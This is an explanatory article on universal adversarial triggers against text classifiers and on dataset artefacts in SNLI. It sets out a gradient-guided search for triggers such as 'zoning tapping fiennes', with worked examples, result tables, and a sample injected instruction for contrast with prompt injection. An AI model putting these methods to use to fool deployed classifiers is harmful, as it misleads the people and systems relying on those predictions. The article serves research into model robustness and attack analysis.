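# Universal adversarial text attacks on classifiers and the role of dataset artefacts

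## What a universal adversarial text is

A universal adversarial text, or trigger, is a short string of words that pushes a text classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) towards one chosen answer when added to almost any text. The best-known example is "zoning tapping fiennes". In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) put these three words in front of film reviews and had a classifier label each review positive or negative. The classifier switched from positive to negative on a review that called its film "Visually imaginative, thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful". Its accuracy on the positive reviews in the test set fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. The words express no opinion about any film, and nobody picked them to suit a particular review.

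### The definition

Write f for the classifier, x for an input text and y for its correct label. The target class ỹ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. A trigger t is a sequence of tokens, and t ⊕ x is the text with the trigger joined to it. Then t is a universal trigger for ỹ if

f(t ⊕ x) = ỹ for most x whose correct label is not ỹ.

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives nearly the same formula but uses "any" instead of "most". "Most" fits the results better, since even the standard example, "zoning tapping fiennes", leaves more than a quarter of positive reviews correctly labelled. Neither paper sets a minimum share of inputs that an attack must fool, so universality is a matter of degree.

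A trigger's effect also depends on where it is inserted. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues varied the insertion point in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2019). Adding one word at the start of a news item cut their classifier's accuracy from 93.42% to 49.72%, but adding one word at the end cut it only to 88.72%. They also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for a particular label, from non-targeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label.

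### How a classifier turns words into a label

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers, and uses these vectors to compute a probability for each label. The loss is a single number that measures how far those probabilities are from a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label, so it is close to zero when the probability is close to one and grows as the probability shrinks. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in an embedding, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number increased slightly.

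Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the loss for the correct labels is low. An attacker leaves the weights alone, changes the trigger instead, and tries to lower the loss for the wrong label:

minimise over t: the average of L(ỹ, f(t ⊕ x)) over many inputs x,

where L is the loss. The averaging is what makes the result universal, since a word that helps on one review and hurts on the rest will score badly.

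To compute the gradient, an attacker needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and a black-box attacker may know nothing about the system. An attacker with white-box access to one model can sometimes attack a black-box model through transfer, which occurs when a trigger computed on one model also works on another. Wallace and colleagues computed one-word triggers on two models and tested them on a third, which had different embeddings and was not used in the search. On one class of examples, the third model's accuracy fell by 90 percentage points on average, slightly more than the accuracy of the two models attacked directly.

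Three designs of classifier recur in this research.

- A recurrent network of the LSTM type processes the tokens in order and carries a running summary forward, with learned gates that control what to keep and what to drop. Li and colleagues' version classifies the text from the summary that remains after the last token.
- A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the text, each of which responds to certain patterns in a window of a few neighbouring words. It then keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the text that occurred.
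- A self-attention model rebuilds each token's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the text. It computes the weights from the tokens themselves, so the same word can count for much in one sentence and little in another.

The embeddings can come from elsewhere. GloVe and FastText are collections of static embeddings that other researchers computed in advance from large bodies of text. Each word has one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. BERT, a large self-attention model trained on general text, produces contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it. Adding a trigger word leaves the original words' vectors unchanged under static embeddings but can change all of them under BERT.

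### The tasks

Six datasets supply most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Input | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | Positive or negative |
| Yelp | A customer's review of a business | Positive or negative |
| AG News | A short news item | World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech |
| SNLI | Two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis | Entailment, neutral or contradiction |
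| MRPC | Two sentences from the news | Whether they are paraphrases |
| SQuAD | A question and a paragraph | The words in the paragraph that answer the question |

In SNLI, each label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise. If the premise is "A man plays guitar on a stage", the hypothesis "A man is performing" follows from it (entailment), "The man is famous" may or may not be true (neutral), and "The man is asleep" cannot be true (contradiction). The attacker adds the trigger to the hypothesis. SQuAD has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker adds a trigger to the paragraph that contains the answer they want, as in "why how because to kill american people". The attack succeeds when the model returns that answer.

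Differences between datasets affect how hard an attack is. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023) gives a length of 19 words for SST-2 film reviews and 40 for AG News items, so a three-word trigger makes up about a seventh of the altered review and about a fourteenth of the altered news item. The number of words an attacker can choose from varies even more. Li and colleagues count 17,356 words in their SST-2 vocabulary and 746,663 in their Yelp vocabulary. Published sizes for SST-2 also differ. The paper on data-free detection lists 67,000 training examples, while *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) puts the whole dataset at 9,613, probably because the larger figure includes phrases taken from inside the sentences.

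### What a trigger is not

Most attacks on text models are input-specific, meaning the attacker computes a separate change for each text. In a typical example, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), a black-box algorithm takes one film review or SNLI pair at a time and searches for an altered version that stays close to the original in meaning and grammar but gets a different prediction. Human judges confirmed that the altered texts still deserved their original labels. With a trigger, the attacker searches only once and reuses the result on new texts.

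Security researchers also use "trigger" to mean the pattern that activates a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data, for instance by adding a rare word to some examples and giving them all the same label, so that the trained model returns that label whenever the word appears. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training and test data. "Zoning tapping fiennes" required no tampering with the training data, because the search found a weakness that ordinary training had left in the classifier. In NIST's terms, this is an evasion attack, which alters only the inputs to a finished model.

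Prompt injection is a third category of attack. It works on language models that follow written instructions. The attacker hides an instruction such as "ignore the review and answer negative" in text that the model will process. Slides by Apostol Vassilev on NIST's website describe manipulation of a model in use as instructing it to give wrong answers. A trigger need not contain an instruction, and a classifier that learned only to sort film reviews could not follow one. The distinction is less clear when a general language model does the classifying, because a string found by search might happen to work as an instruction.

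### When a changed prediction is not an error

If an attacker puts "terrible" in front of a positive review and the classifier labels it negative, it isn't obvious that the classifier is wrong. Behjati and colleagues count a text as adversarial only if a human observer would still assign it the original's class. A long, enthusiastic review with a stray "terrible" at the front probably passes that test. "Terrible a charming film" may not, and a classifier that gives weight to "terrible" is at least using a word relevant to sentiment.

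Researchers address this problem by filtering. Wallace and colleagues used a list of sentiment words to rule out what they call degenerate triggers, such as "amazing" for negative reviews. Li and colleagues did the same and also restricted their tests to texts of more than ten words, reasoning that a few added words change the meaning of a long text less. But their triggers for the negative class on Yelp still include "Horrible" and "inedible". In some of the successful attacks on Yelp, the trigger may therefore have supplied real evidence for the label, and the published success rates do not separate these cases from plain errors.

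SNLI has the same problem, and Wallace and colleagues describe no filter for it. One of their strongest triggers for contradiction is "nobody". "Nobody a man is performing" is ungrammatical, but a reader might well take it as a denial, which would make "contradiction" a fair answer. Adding "sad" moves entailed pairs to neutral, and a premise about a man with a guitar does not establish that he is sad. These examples seem to be weaker evidence of a malfunction than "zoning tapping fiennes", which has no bearing on whether a film is good. The SQuAD attacks are even clearer evidence. In one, the paragraph explains that Nikola Tesla walked 8 to 10 miles a day for exercise, and no reader would conclude from the added words that he did it "to kill american people".

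### From images to text, and why universality matters

The idea came from computer vision. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v of small pixel changes that would alter a classifier's answer on most natural images. The size of v had to stay below a limit ξ, and the answer for x + v had to differ from the answer for the image x with probability at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then scales the pattern back to within the limit. On six networks, patterns that moved no pixel value by more than 10 (out of 255) changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 images not used to compute them. A pattern computed for one of the networks also changed more than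 half of the labels on each of the other five.

Behjati and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the image paper, believed theirs was the first universal attack on text classifiers. Wallace and colleagues developed theirs in parallel. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so the search has to jump from one word to another, and the attack is limited by the number of words instead of the size of the change. A trigger is also harder to hide than a faint pattern in an image. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, point out that triggers are often ungrammatical and easy to tell from natural text, and they set out to build more natural ones.

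The reason to worry about universal attacks in particular did carry over. An input-specific attacker has to run a search for every text, usually with access to the model. Someone who uses a trigger needs only the string, which one person can compute and anyone can copy. They need no technical skill, and no access to the model at that point. Where triggers transfer between models, the person who computes the string can use their own model instead of the target.

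Triggers also have a scientific use. If the same three words flip a model's predictions on most reviews, they must exploit something the model does across inputs, whereas a change that flips the prediction on one review may only exploit a quirk of that review. Wallace and colleagues therefore treat triggers as a way to find out what general patterns a model has learned. This use raises the question of dataset artefacts, which are features that correlate with a label because of how people made the dataset.

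### Two measures of success

Some papers report how far accuracy falls when the trigger is present. Others report the attack success rate, which Li and colleagues define as the share of test examples outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. With two labels, one figure can be calculated from the other. An accuracy of 29.1% on positive reviews means that the classifier called 70.9% of them negative. The success rate slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the classifier misclassified 13.8% of those reviews even without the trigger.

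When a classifier has three labels, a trigger can greatly reduce accuracy without producing the label the attacker wants. One of Wallace and colleagues' SNLI models classified 89.46% of entailed pairs correctly. Adding "nobody" reduced that to 0.15%, and adding "sad" reduced it to 0.50%, so the two words lowered accuracy by about the same amount. But the model labelled 99.43% of the pairs as contradiction with "nobody" and only 5.31% with "sad", which instead led it to label 94.19% as neutral, so "sad" barely works as a trigger for contradiction.

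Accuracy over a whole test set can also mislead because a successful attack and random guessing can give the same score. The AG News test set has four classes of equal size, so a trigger that makes the classifier label every item Sci/Tech still leaves accuracy at 25%, because the genuine Sci/Tech items are labelled correctly. Behjati and colleagues reached 25.01% with ten words. A classifier that guessed at random would also score about 25%, but the success rate for Sci/Tech would be near 100% with the trigger and about 25% with random guessing.

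Image researchers distinguish a similar pair of measures under other names. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines the fooling ratio as the share of predictions that change at all, and the targeted fooling ratio as the share that become the chosen label. For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues count a success only when the model returns the exact target phrase, so an answer with one extra word counts as a failure even if it is just as wrong.

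## How gradient search finds a trigger

Wallace and colleagues search for the trigger with the lowest expected loss for the target class. The attacker's goal is a high success rate, but that rate is a poor guide for the search because it changes only when a prediction changes. If a word lowers the classifier's confidence in "positive" from 95% to 60%, the success rate stays the same but the loss falls.

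For an attack that makes a classifier label positive reviews as negative, the expectation is an average over positive reviews only. The attacker approximates it with batches of labelled examples. Wallace and colleagues took these examples from the development set, which is separate from the training and test data, and evaluated the finished triggers on the test set.

The trigger with the lowest loss doesn't always have the highest success rate. Suppose one trigger produces 60% confidence in "negative" on every review. Its success rate is 100% and its average loss is 0.51. Another trigger produces 99% confidence on nine reviews in ten and 1% on the tenth. Its success rate is 90%, but its average loss is 0.47, so an attacker who minimises the loss would choose the second trigger.

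### Why gradient descent does not work on words

An attacker cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. Li and colleagues counted 17,356 words in the SST-2 vocabulary, which allows about 5.2 trillion three-word sequences, and the attacker would have to test each one on many reviews.

Training a classifier is easier in this respect because its weights are continuous. Gradient descent can shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the result is still a valid weight. Words have no in-between values. An attacker can run gradient descent on a trigger's embeddings, but the result will almost certainly not match the embedding of any word. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2019 attack by Gao and Oates that stays in embedding space and adds the same small vector to every token's embedding. This causes misclassification, but an attacker who can only submit text can't add the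 vector.

### HotFlip's estimate

The usual solution comes from an attack on classifiers that read text character by character. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per symbol of the alphabet, in which the entry for the character present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b is then a fixed step: −1 in the entry for a and +1 in the entry for b. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss J changes along each entry, so the estimated effect of the swap is

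∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a).

The attacker runs the model once on the text (a forward pass) and computes the gradient once (a backward pass) to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position. Finding the exact effects would take a separate forward pass for each swap. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, a search for r changes that keeps b alternatives open takes on the order of br forward and backward passes, compared with brL|V| forward passes for the exact version, where L is the number of characters in the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet.

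The same idea carries over to words. A model obtains a word's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector by a matrix that holds all the embeddings. By the chain rule, the gradient entry for a word is therefore the dot product of that word's embedding with g, the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The difference above becomes

score(e′) = (e′ − e) · g,

where e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a candidate replacement. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It treats the loss as if it went on rising or falling in a straight line, at its current rate, all the way from e to e′. For a universal trigger, Wallace and colleagues take g as the average gradient over a batch of texts.

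Unlike a trigger search, HotFlip is input-specific and raises the loss for the correct label. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto shifts the classifier's prediction from World (57% confidence) to Sci/Tech (95%). When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced whole words in SST reviews, they accepted a replacement only if it was the same part of speech and had a similar embedding, since turning "good" into "bad" changes what a review means. Under these constraints, they found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the correctly classified reviews. A trigger avoids this limit because it is added to the review and replaces none of its words. The attacker swaps only words within the trigger and can therefore choose from nearly the whole vocabulary.

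Researchers still use the formula, and not only for attacks. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to find the word changes in a language model's written reasoning that would most hinder another model from learning by copying that reasoning.

### A worked example

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The trigger's current token has the embedding (0, 0), and the batch consists of two positive reviews. The gradient of the loss for "negative" is (1.0, −0.5) on the first review and (0.2, −1.1) on the second, so the average gradient is (0.6, −0.8). Four candidates could replace the token.

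| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss, review 1 | Review 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| D | (−1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The average for C, for instance, is (−1 × 0.6) + (1 × −0.8) = −1.4. This is the largest estimated fall, so the attacker chooses C. Candidate D is a reasonable choice for attacking the first review alone, but it makes the second review harder to flip and, on average, slightly weakens the attack.

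The attacker doesn't need the two middle columns, because the score is linear and averaging the gradients first gives the same answer as averaging the scores. Each candidate then requires one dot product, however many reviews are in the batch. Wallace and colleagues found that scoring the entire vocabulary this way took less computation than a single forward pass on every model they considered.

### The full loop

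The attacker first chooses the trigger's length. Longer triggers work better but are more conspicuous. A three-word attack on positive reviews then proceeds as follows.

1. Start with "the the the" and put it in front of every review in a batch.
2. Run the classifier, compute the loss for "negative", and average the gradient over the batch at each of the three positions.
3. At each position, score every word in the vocabulary with the formula and keep the k words with the lowest scores. Wallace and colleagues used k = 20 for sentiment and k = 40 for SNLI. Words on a published list of sentiment words are not eligible.
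4. Put each of the k candidates for the first position into the trigger, run the classifier on the batch, and record the true loss. Keep the best candidate and go on to the second position, then the third.
5. Take a new batch and repeat until the trigger stops improving.

One round takes 60 forward passes over the batch, where testing every word at every position would take about 52,000.

In step 4, the attacker chooses one word before moving to the next position. Beam search delays that choice. With a beam of five, the attacker keeps the five best partial triggers, extends each with 20 candidates at the next position, and keeps the five of the resulting 100 that have the best true loss. This can retain a word that scores only moderately well alone but works well with its neighbours. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search helped little or not at all in classification, where they used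 a beam of one, but helped a good deal on SQuAD, where the added words must combine to make a planted answer convincing.

The choice of starting words also mattered little. Wallace and colleagues started from the token nearest the centre of all the embeddings, and from several random triggers, and the final losses were similar. They concluded that many effective triggers exist, so "zoning tapping fiennes" is probably not special.

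### Why the attacker checks the true loss

Step 4 is necessary because the estimate is inexact. The straight-line assumption is reliable only for small moves, and the distance from one word to another is often large. In the worked example, suppose the average loss starts at 2.0, and the estimated loss is 0.6 after a switch to C and 1.2 after a switch to B. If the loss curves upwards on the way to C, running the classifier might give 1.5 for C and 1.1 for B. An attacker who keeps only the top candidate would then choose C, but checking the top two would show that B gives the lower loss.

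Errors of this kind are common. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, used the same estimate to attack dense retrievers, which match search queries to passages by comparing their vectors. The word with the best estimate was the best replacement only 9% of the time, and the best replacement was among the top ten 58% of the time. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that make language models malfunction, also attributes the inaccuracy to tokens that lie far from the current one. These findings come from other kinds of model, but they fit Wallace and colleagues' result on film reviews, where checking more candidates greatly improved five-word triggers.

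The estimate was weaker still on a larger model. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for prompts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones helped. The helpful tokens were spread almost evenly over the ranking, so a better estimate hardly made a token more likely to help, though the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. Starting points also mattered more, and runs from the same prompt often ended far apart. Triggering a wrong label is presumably easier, because many words will do, whereas a feature may respond to only a few.

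*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the gradient contributes by rerunning the attack on SST and comparing it with a search that draws words at random and keeps those with the lowest true loss. The gradient search produced "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews in the development set from 91.0% to 8.6%. The random search produced "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut it to 11.3%. The gap was wider for negative reviews, where accuracy fell to 9.3% with the gradient and 20.3% without it.

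In this experiment, much of the attack's strength comes from checking the true loss, and the gradient mainly narrows down which candidates to check. I would not extend this conclusion to the original attack.

 

Arockiaraj and colleagues evidently allowed sentiment words, and in a vocabulary full of words like "pointless" and "lifeless", even random draws will soon find an effective trigger. Words like "zoning" may be much harder to find by chance. The rerun also shows why the lexicon matters. Without it, the search returns insults like "sucks lifeless lifeless", and the classifier is reacting to the opinion they express.

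### Moving through embedding space instead

Behjati and colleagues found their triggers with a different method, projected gradient descent. They start from random words and take the training texts one at a time. For each trigger word, they compute the gradient of the loss, use it to move the word's embedding by a set step size, and replace the word with the one whose embedding is nearest to the new point. They measure nearness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths. In a targeted attack they move the embedding against the gradient of the target label's loss, and in a non-targeted attack they move it along the gradient of the correct label's loss.

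Wallace and colleagues also tried a projected method, with ordinary straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. In the worked example, its result depends on the step size. A step of 0.5 against the average gradient leads from (0, 0) to (−0.3, 0.4), where the nearest token is still the current one, so nothing changes. A step of 0.8 leads to (−0.48, 0.64), which is nearest to B, and a step of 1 leads to (−0.6, 0.8), which is nearest to C. HotFlip's formula has no step size and compares all four candidates directly. The projected method also accepts the nearest word without checking whether the loss has fallen.

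Wallace and colleagues found that HotFlip's approximation converged faster and used it for all their experiments. In Arockiaraj and colleagues' rerun, a nearest-neighbour search on positive SST reviews got stuck at "not its forefront", which left accuracy at 68.0%. But on SNLI the same method found "nobody" and did as well as the gradient search with re-scoring. A cruder search seems adequate when one word is enough and many words work.

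In Behjati and colleagues' experiments on AG News, a single word, "abandonware", roughly halved the accuracy of their LSTM. Two words, "stellarators" and "non-OS", brought it down to 30.05%, and three brought it to 25.35%, close to the floor of 25%. Five words picked at random, with no search, lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so having odd words at the front does not by itself explain the effect.

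The one-word result depends heavily on the classifier's design. One word lowered accuracy only from 93.23% to 89.07% on an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, and from 92.80% to 87.92% on an LSTM that averages its outputs over all the words. With three words, accuracy fell below 29% on both. The target class also matters. In targeted attacks with one word, accuracy fell to 55.65% when the target was Sci/Tech but only to 84.76% when it was Business. Behjati and colleagues suggest that Sci/Tech is easier to target because technical words rarely occur in the other categories.

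### Results on film reviews

Wallace and colleagues published their results in November 2019 and attacked classifiers of that time, none of which was a fine-tuned BERT. Their sentiment classifier, a bidirectional LSTM with static embeddings, labelled 86.4% of SST reviews correctly.

| Attack on SST | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
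| Negative to positive | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |

"Blutarsky" is a character in the film *Animal House* and "comedy" is a genre, so neither word expresses praise. But "comedy" has a positive association in the data. Arockiaraj and colleagues list it among the three most frequent words in positive SST training sentences, excluding very common words.

Lengthening the trigger has a large effect at first and a smaller one later. One word reduced accuracy on positive reviews by about 40 percentage points, to 46%. Ten words reduced it to 13%, with the last seven together accounting for about 16 points. A ten-word trigger is also long relative to a typical SST review of 19 words, making up about a third of the combined text.

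Wallace and colleagues attacked a second sentiment classifier that used ELMo, a system of contextual embeddings built from LSTMs. ELMo has fixed vectors for characters but not for words, so the attack searched for a made-up four-character word instead of scoring a list of word embeddings. Adding "u^{b" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" reduced it on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. These strings have no meaning, so the new labels can't be a reasonable reading of the text. They are also easy to spot, and a spell-checker would probably remove them.

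### Results on SNLI

For SNLI, one word in front of the hypothesis was enough. Wallace and colleagues computed the triggers by averaging the gradients of ESIM, which is built on LSTMs, and Decomposable Attention (DA), which matches up the words of the two sentences and compares them. Both models used GloVe embeddings. The attack had no access to a third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the words they tested.

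| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
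| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |
| Contradiction | impress | 80.44 | 63.79 | 70.56 |

On entailed pairs, each of the five best triggers reduced all three models' accuracy to below 2%. On neutral pairs, only ESIM's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The other two models still classified between 8% and 29% of the neutral pairs correctly, although Wallace and colleagues describe accuracy on these pairs as nearly zero too.

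*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) extends the doubt about whether "nobody" causes a real error to all SNLI triggers, and proposes adding a second term to the search that favours triggers which preserve the original meaning. The objection is less convincing for "sisters", because putting that word in front of a sentence does not negate it. Arockiaraj and colleagues found this trigger by random search, and it cut accuracy on entailed pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%.

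Accuracy fell much less on contradiction pairs. The five best words lowered it by an average of 8 percentage points for ESIM, 18 for DA and 19 for DA with ELMo. When a trigger changed a model's prediction, the new label was almost always neutral. With "joyously", DA labelled 29.04% of the contradiction pairs neutral and 0.03% entailment, the latter down from 5.10% without a trigger. None of the five words made the models more likely to predict entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with words shared between the two sentences, which a fixed trigger cannot supply for every pair.

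Arockiaraj and colleagues list "mars" as a trigger for turning neutral pairs into entailment, and it cut accuracy on neutral pairs from 88.1% to 1.4%. But their gradient search also returned "mars" for turning entailment into contradiction. The model therefore probably classified the neutral pairs as contradictions too, so the low accuracy is weak evidence that the attack reached its target.

Transfer to the held-out model was nearly complete for entailment. On neutral pairs, the average drop was 64 percentage points, about the same as for DA and less than the 81 points for ESIM. But the held-out model had the same architecture as one of the two attacked models, and all three were trained on the SNLI training set. The experiment therefore tests transfer to new embeddings and does not show whether the words would work on a model trained on different data.

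## What a dataset artefact is and how it is measured

Wallace and colleagues saw their triggers as confirming that SNLI models exploit biases in the training data. These biases are dataset artefacts because they come from how people made the dataset rather than from the task itself. The word "nobody" is an example. It occurs mostly in SNLI's contradictions, even though whether a sentence is a contradiction depends on the sentence it is paired with.

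### How crowd workers create artefacts

The premises in SNLI are photo captions from Flickr. For each caption, a crowd worker (someone paid to do small tasks online) wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. A worker who wants to finish quickly can use the same method for every caption, and an easy one for contradictions is to deny that anyone is there. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of "A boy in a large pool", which becomes "Nobody is in a pool".

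Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found signs of several such methods. For contradictions, workers seem to have used words like "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", which contradicts the many captions about dogs. For entailment, they seem to have replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, they added something the caption leaves open, such as a reason or an adjective like "tall". The guidelines may have encouraged some of this, since their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors".

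Besides single words, artefacts can include a hypothesis's length and its word overlap with the premise. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8% use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. This overlap fits Wallace and colleagues' suspicion that models associate entailment with shared words.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave nearly the same instructions to three language models instead of people, and the resulting hypotheses had even stronger artefacts. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set with about 45,000 contradictions. Two of the words that marked Llama 2's hypotheses as neutral, "Someone" and "catch", came from the example in the prompt. This supports the idea that instructions and examples shape artefacts,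 since the writers changed but the procedure stayed nearly the same. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same captions, which is evidence against the possibility that the models imitated SNLI itself.

### Classifiers that never see the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier learns from the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. If a label could be worked out only by comparing the hypothesis with its premise, this classifier could do no better than the majority baseline, which is the accuracy from always giving the most common label. On SNLI's test set, the majority baseline is 34.3%.

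Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. Also in 2018, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reached 69.0% with a bidirectional LSTM in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and Proebsting and Poliak later reached 72% with BERT. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from sources including fiction, letters and telephone calls, fastText scored 53.9% against a majority baseline of 35.4%.

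If the classifier recognised a reliable clue in some hypotheses and guessed on the rest, it would need clues in about half of all the hypotheses, not two-thirds, to score 67%, because it would get about a third of the rest right by guessing.

The clue may not be an artefact, either. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. In one of the six, the hypotheses state whether something in an event had a certain property, and the classifier correctly rejected "The campaign was sentient". Campaigns are never sentient, so this is knowledge about the world. In another, software had made hypotheses by replacing words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often made the hypotheses ungrammatical. Among the hypotheses that the classifier labelled correctly, 20% of those not entailed were grammatical, compared with 88% of those entailed. This looks much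 more like an artefact, because the grammar errors came from the software.

Gururangan and colleagues also asked whether models that do see the premise depend on the same clues. They called a test example "easy" if fastText had got it right and "hard" if not, then tested three standard models, including the two designs that Wallace and colleagues later attacked.

| Model | All of SNLI's test set | Easy | Hard |
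|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

They concluded that most of the models' success comes from the easy examples, but this would be true of almost any model, since two-thirds of the examples are easy. The gap of 21 to 23 points between easy and hard examples is more informative and suggests that the models rely on clues in the hypothesis. But they still got about 70% of the hard examples right, which they could hardly have done without using the premise. They may also have got some easy examples right through valid inference, such as from "dog" to "animal", even if the word "animal" is also an artefact.

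### Pointwise mutual information

To find the words that give a label away, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ].

The numerator is how often the word and the class occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. An equivalent form is log [ p(class | word) / p(class) ], which compares the class's frequency among texts containing the word with its frequency among all texts. A PMI of zero means that the word carries no information about the class.

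Suppose a dataset has two equally frequent classes, so that p(class) is 0.5, and take logarithms to base 2. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Times in the class | Times in the other class | PMI | PMI with add-10 smoothing | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 3.3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 | 29 | −3.91 | −1.18 | −5.1 |
| D | 600 | 400 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 6.3 |

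Word A always occurs in the class, so its PMI is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1, the highest possible value. Word C occurs in the class once in 30 times, so its PMI is log₂(0.033 / 0.5), or about −3.9. Word B also scores 1, but it occurs only once, and that occurrence had to fall in one class or the other, so it is little evidence that B is related to the class. The evidence for A is much stronger, because an unrelated word would land in the class 11 times out of 11 with a probability of only 1 in 2,048. Every word that occurs once gets the top score for the class it occurs in. As Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems*, a strict ranking by PMI would therefore return words that appear only once in the dataset.

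Smoothing reduces the problem. With add-10 smoothing, the analyst adds 10 to each word's count in each class before computing the score. Word A then has 21 of 31 occurrences in the class and scores 0.44. Word B has 11 of 21 and scores 0.07. Word D's score barely changes, because 10 is small next to its real counts. The analyst chooses how much to add, and this choice affects the ranking. Gururangan and colleagues added 100, which would lower even word A's score to 0.07.

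Poliak and colleagues instead used the plain proportion p(class | word), ignored words with fewer than five occurrences, and ranked the highest-scoring words by frequency. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in their count, always in a contradiction. In Proebsting and Poliak's larger sample, it occurred 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, so even 52 occurrences were too few to show the exceptions.

Gardner and colleagues replaced the cutoff with a statistical test:

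z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p̂ is the proportion of the word's n occurrences that fall in the class, and p₀ is the proportion expected by chance. The score grows with both the strength of the correlation and the number of occurrences. (The formula is an approximation for large n, so the value for word B means little.) SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and some would look suspicious by luck alone, so they used a strict threshold, which works out at a z-score of about 5. Word D would pass and word A would not.

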